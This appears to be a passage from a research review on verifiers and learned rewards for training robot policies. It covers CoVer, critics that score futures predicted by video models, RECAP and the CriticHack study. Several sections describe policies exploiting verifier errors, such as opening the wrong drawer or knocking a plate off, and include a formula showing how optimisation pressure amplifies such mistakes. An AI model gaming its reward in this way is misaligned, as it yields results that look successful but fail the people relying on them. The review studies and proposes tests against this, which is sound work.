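A robot can move skilfully but do the wrong task. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, give the example of a robot that should put a plastic container in a drawer but puts it in the oven. Their verifier, CoVer, scores how well an action matches the scene and the instruction. Before the robot starts, a VLM writes several versions of the instruction. The policy then proposes several actions for each version, and CoVer picks the best version and action.

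CoVer learned from 20 million examples without any labelled failures. One network turns the images and instruction into a list of numbers $f$, and another does the same for the action, $a$. In a batch of $B$ examples, training makes each $f_i$ match its own action better than the other actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{f_i \cdot a_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{f_i \cdot a_j}}$$

A second term does the same in the other direction. The other actions in the batch serve as synthetic negatives and, like RoboReward's swapped instructions, include few examples of the right task done badly.

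Kwok, Zhang and colleagues compared CoVer, which uses the data to train a verifier, with training the policy further on the same data. CoVer did 22 points better on familiar simulated tasks, 13 on unfamiliar ones and 45 on a real robot. So the data was more useful for training a verifier than for more imitation, at least for following instructions.

### Scoring futures that haven't happened

A verifier can judge an action's result before the robot moves if a video model predicts that result. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) trains a VLM on successful and failed attempts, then uses it to choose among futures that a video model generates. Average success rose by 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation. DGAC searches for corrections in a similar way.

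This adds a second source of error, because the video model may predict a clean pour where the real robot would spill. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured the effect by pairing 32,000 imagined videos with what happened when a simulated robot carried out the same actions. Their verifier predicts a utility score, which it learns from a fixed formula applied to the real result:

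$$u = (0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E)(0.35 + 0.65S)$$

The letters stand for progress, correct goal, manipulation quality, stability of execution and safety, each scored from 0 to 1. The utility of unsafe or unsuccessful actions is also capped. An action that scores 0 on safety and 1 on everything else gets a utility of at most 0.339.

In each test, the verifier had to pick which of five short action sequences had the best real result. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time if no results tied.

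| What the verifier received | Best candidate chosen |
|---|---|
| First image, instruction and actions | 30.0% |
| The same, with imagined video | 33.1% |
| The same, with recorded video | 50.5% |

Imagined video helped only a little, and far less than a recording of what happened. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that video models predict hands much better than objects.

Kong and colleagues then used the verifier to choose demonstrations. In 310 of 384 situations, an alternative scored higher than the existing demonstration. In 219 of those 310 cases (71%), the alternative was worse than the existing demonstration when the robot carried it out. Choosing the highest score favours candidates whose scores are too high. Average real utility still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because the gains from good replacements exceeded the losses from bad ones.

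To reduce these errors, the team trained an auditor, a second model that estimates when a high score is likely to be wrong. Its labels came from cases where predicted utility was at least 0.58 but real utility was at most 0.42. The system then accepted an alternative only if its score was clearly higher and the auditor's risk estimate was low. This cut replacements to 111, of which 59 were worse than the original.

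The table shows how policies did after imitating each selection, averaged over three training runs.

| Selection | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Existing demonstrations | 73.3% |
| Highest predicted utility | 74.2% |
| Highest utility, with a minimum advantage | 74.8% |
| The same, with the auditor | 76.3% |

The auditor's benefit was small but appeared in all three runs. Kong and colleagues also tested the system on recorded videos of a real robot. Clean completions, with no collisions or unnecessary recoveries, rose from 35 to 42 of 60 selected attempts, but this increase could be due to chance.

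In this method, the policy imitates what the robot did, not the imagined video, so a wrong prediction can lead it to imitate a poor example but not an impossible movement. Methods such as WMPO instead run reinforcement learning inside the video model, so the policy can learn actions that work only in the model's predictions. HaWMPO is designed to prevent this by estimating how reliable each video is and adjusting the reward accordingly.

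### How RECAP trains on outcomes and corrections

RECAP, the method behind π*0.6, makes its verifier from outcome labels and then uses it to label individual actions. Each round has these steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people supply outcome labels and occasional interventions.
2. A value function $V$ learns to predict the total future reward, which for a success is minus the number of steps left.
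3. The value function estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better things went than expected over the next $N$ steps:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

4. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, the action gets the text label "Advantage: positive". Otherwise, it gets "Advantage: negative". A person's corrections always count as positive.
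5. The policy learns by imitation from all the recordings, with the label as an extra input. At run time, the label is always positive.

Suppose that before the robot tilts the cup, the value function predicts that 100 steps remain. After 20 steps, it predicts that 70 remain. The advantage is $-20 - 70 + 100 = 10$, so the robot is 10 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead fumbles the cup and the prediction after those 20 steps is 95, the advantage is −15. A spill that neither slows the robot nor changes the outcome label does not affect the advantage.

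Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successes per hour, which increases with both speed and reliability. The table compares the final policies with versions that had learned from demonstrations but hadn't yet practised on the robot.

| Task | Time limit | Throughput | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | up by half over two rounds | over 90% |
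| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | more than doubled | below 90%, with about half as many failures |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | more than doubled | over 90%, with about half as many failures |
| Assemble and stack a box | 600 seconds | doubled after two rounds | about 90% for folding and labelling the box |

The T-shirt policy improved with 300 attempts per round and no corrections. Box assembly needed 600 independent attempts and 360 with corrections per round, and its throughput fell after the first round before rising. In another test, the policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts with a stricter success label, it succeeded 97% of the time.

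Results also depend on how the policy uses the advantages. With the same data, a method that gives poor actions less weight reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower policies. RECAP had much higher throughput, perhaps because it also learns from poor actions.

RECAP optimizes less strongly against its verifier than most reinforcement learning does, because the policy imitates actions that a person or robot has already taken, and a person labels every outcome. The value function is also trained on new attempts in each round, which can correct its errors. Labeling outcomes, making corrections and resetting the scene take a lot of human work.

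π0.7 later learned from recordings that π*0.6 had made during this training, along with their quality labels. One general policy then matched the specialised ones, and had higher throughput on the harder laundry task and box assembly. So training against a reward can also produce better recordings for other robots to imitate.

### When success and failure rise together

Replacing the person with a fixed learned verifier makes training much cheaper, but the policy can then learn to exploit the same verifier errors throughout training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to open the middle of several drawers. The upper drawer was already partly open, and a "wrong-object failure" meant the robot pulled that drawer further out and didn't complete the task.

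The initial policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and made this mistake 14.1% of the time. The policy then made 5,040 attempts in each training run. The table shows how many percentage points each rate rose with each reward.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Judged by success alone, all three rewards worked. The same thing happened on a real robot. Over 120 trials per condition, success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure. Wrong-object failures also rose, from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer but only to 10.0% with the simulator's measure.

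Testing Robometer beforehand in the usual way wouldn't have revealed the problem. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But this figure combines two very different results:

$$0.85 \approx 0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91$$

About 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer, and Robometer could barely distinguish these from successes. It seems to have detected that the robot was opening a drawer, but not which one. Most of the other failures were easy to recognise because the robot achieved very little.

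This complicates the earlier training results for RoboReward and Robometer, because a higher success rate doesn't rule out an increase in some particular failure.

### Predicting what training will amplify

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the reward but also penalises the policy for moving away from its initial behaviour. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy produces an attempt $\tau$ with probability

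$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $r$ is the verifier's score. A smaller $\beta$ means a harder search.

Suppose that at first, in the example with the nuts, 20% of attempts are clean pours, like A; 5% knock the plate off, like D; and 75% pour nothing, like C. The verifier doesn't detect the falling plate and scores A 0.9, D 1.0 and C 0.2.

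| Search | A: clean pour | D: plate knocked off | C: nothing comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 3% | 97% | 0% |

Clean pours and broken plates both increase at first, because both replace attempts in which nothing happens. Once almost none of those attempts remain, the policy can raise its score only by replacing clean pours with broken plates, and success collapses. Stopping training early would avoid the collapse but still leave several times as many broken plates as before training.

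Under weak pressure, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average of the attempts it could replace. A mistake can therefore become more common even if the verifier scores success higher. On the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts.

A team can use this to test a reward before training. It lets the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, labels the outcomes and compares the average score for each outcome. Luo and colleagues tried the test on nine combinations of task, initial policy and reward, and it was right every time. They made seven of the nine predictions before training. In one arrangement of a stacking task, the test predicted that Robometer would favour the wrong cube, and training increased wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements it predicted no increase,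 and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

The team also repaired the reward without labelling any attempts. After each simulated attempt, a program returned every object that the instruction didn't mention to its original position, then redrew the images for Robometer to score. Opening the upper drawer therefore no longer earned credit. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as when the simulator's measure of completion was used as the reward.

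This repair works only in a simulator, and only for mistakes that involve objects the instruction doesn't mention. It wouldn't help with attempt D, because the instruction mentions the plate, and it wouldn't stop a robot from learning to pour roughly. The test before training is more general, but someone has to think of the mistake and label it.

### Are cheap verifiers always less credible?

In *No Free Checker*, Wan and colleagues find that more available verifiers are less credible, which would explain many of these problems. They call a verifier "available" if its scores are easy to get and come early and often, and "credible" if a high score is good evidence of success at the task. They compare people, rules, learned verifiers and signals from inside the policy, such as its uncertainty.

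Results from this and earlier sections support the claim only partly.

| Comparison | More available | More credible | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined and recorded video, for choosing actions | imagined video | recorded video | yes |
| RoboReward and a person, as rewards on a real robot | RoboReward | the person, with 33 successes in 40 trials against 26 | probably |
| Robometer and the simulator's measure, on the drawer task | the simulator's measure | the simulator's measure | no |
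| FLORA and GPT-6 Astra, for grading outcomes | FLORA | FLORA | no |

The simulator's measure, like the success test in SimpleVLA-RL, costs almost nothing to run. The main cost is arguably in building the simulator and writing the test, and Wan and colleagues say that rules are cheap only once the necessary information is available. The third row may fit if set-up costs are included, but including them makes the claim harder to test, because a learned verifier also has a set-up cost, which its developers spread across thousands of users.

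FLORA is a clearer exception, because training on the right judgements made it better at this task than a larger model that probably costs far more to run. SAFE also doesn't fit neatly into one family. It belongs to the survey's most available family because it uses the policy's internal numbers, but it is trained on outcome labels to interpret them.

The claim therefore seems a reasonable rule of thumb for choosing between a person and a model, but a poor one for choosing between models. A signal's credibility also depends on how it is used. Robometer's scores were good enough to filter finished attempts in Liang and colleagues' benchmark, but a policy trained against them learned to open the wrong drawer.

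A small number of human judgements can make an automated verifier safer to use. Luo and colleagues' test needed labels for 120 to 512 attempts, whereas a person supplying the reward for a single training run would have had to label 5,040. However, the labelled attempts come from the initial policy, and training can produce mistakes that this policy never made. A team could repeat the test halfway through training and still label far fewer attempts than if people judged them all.
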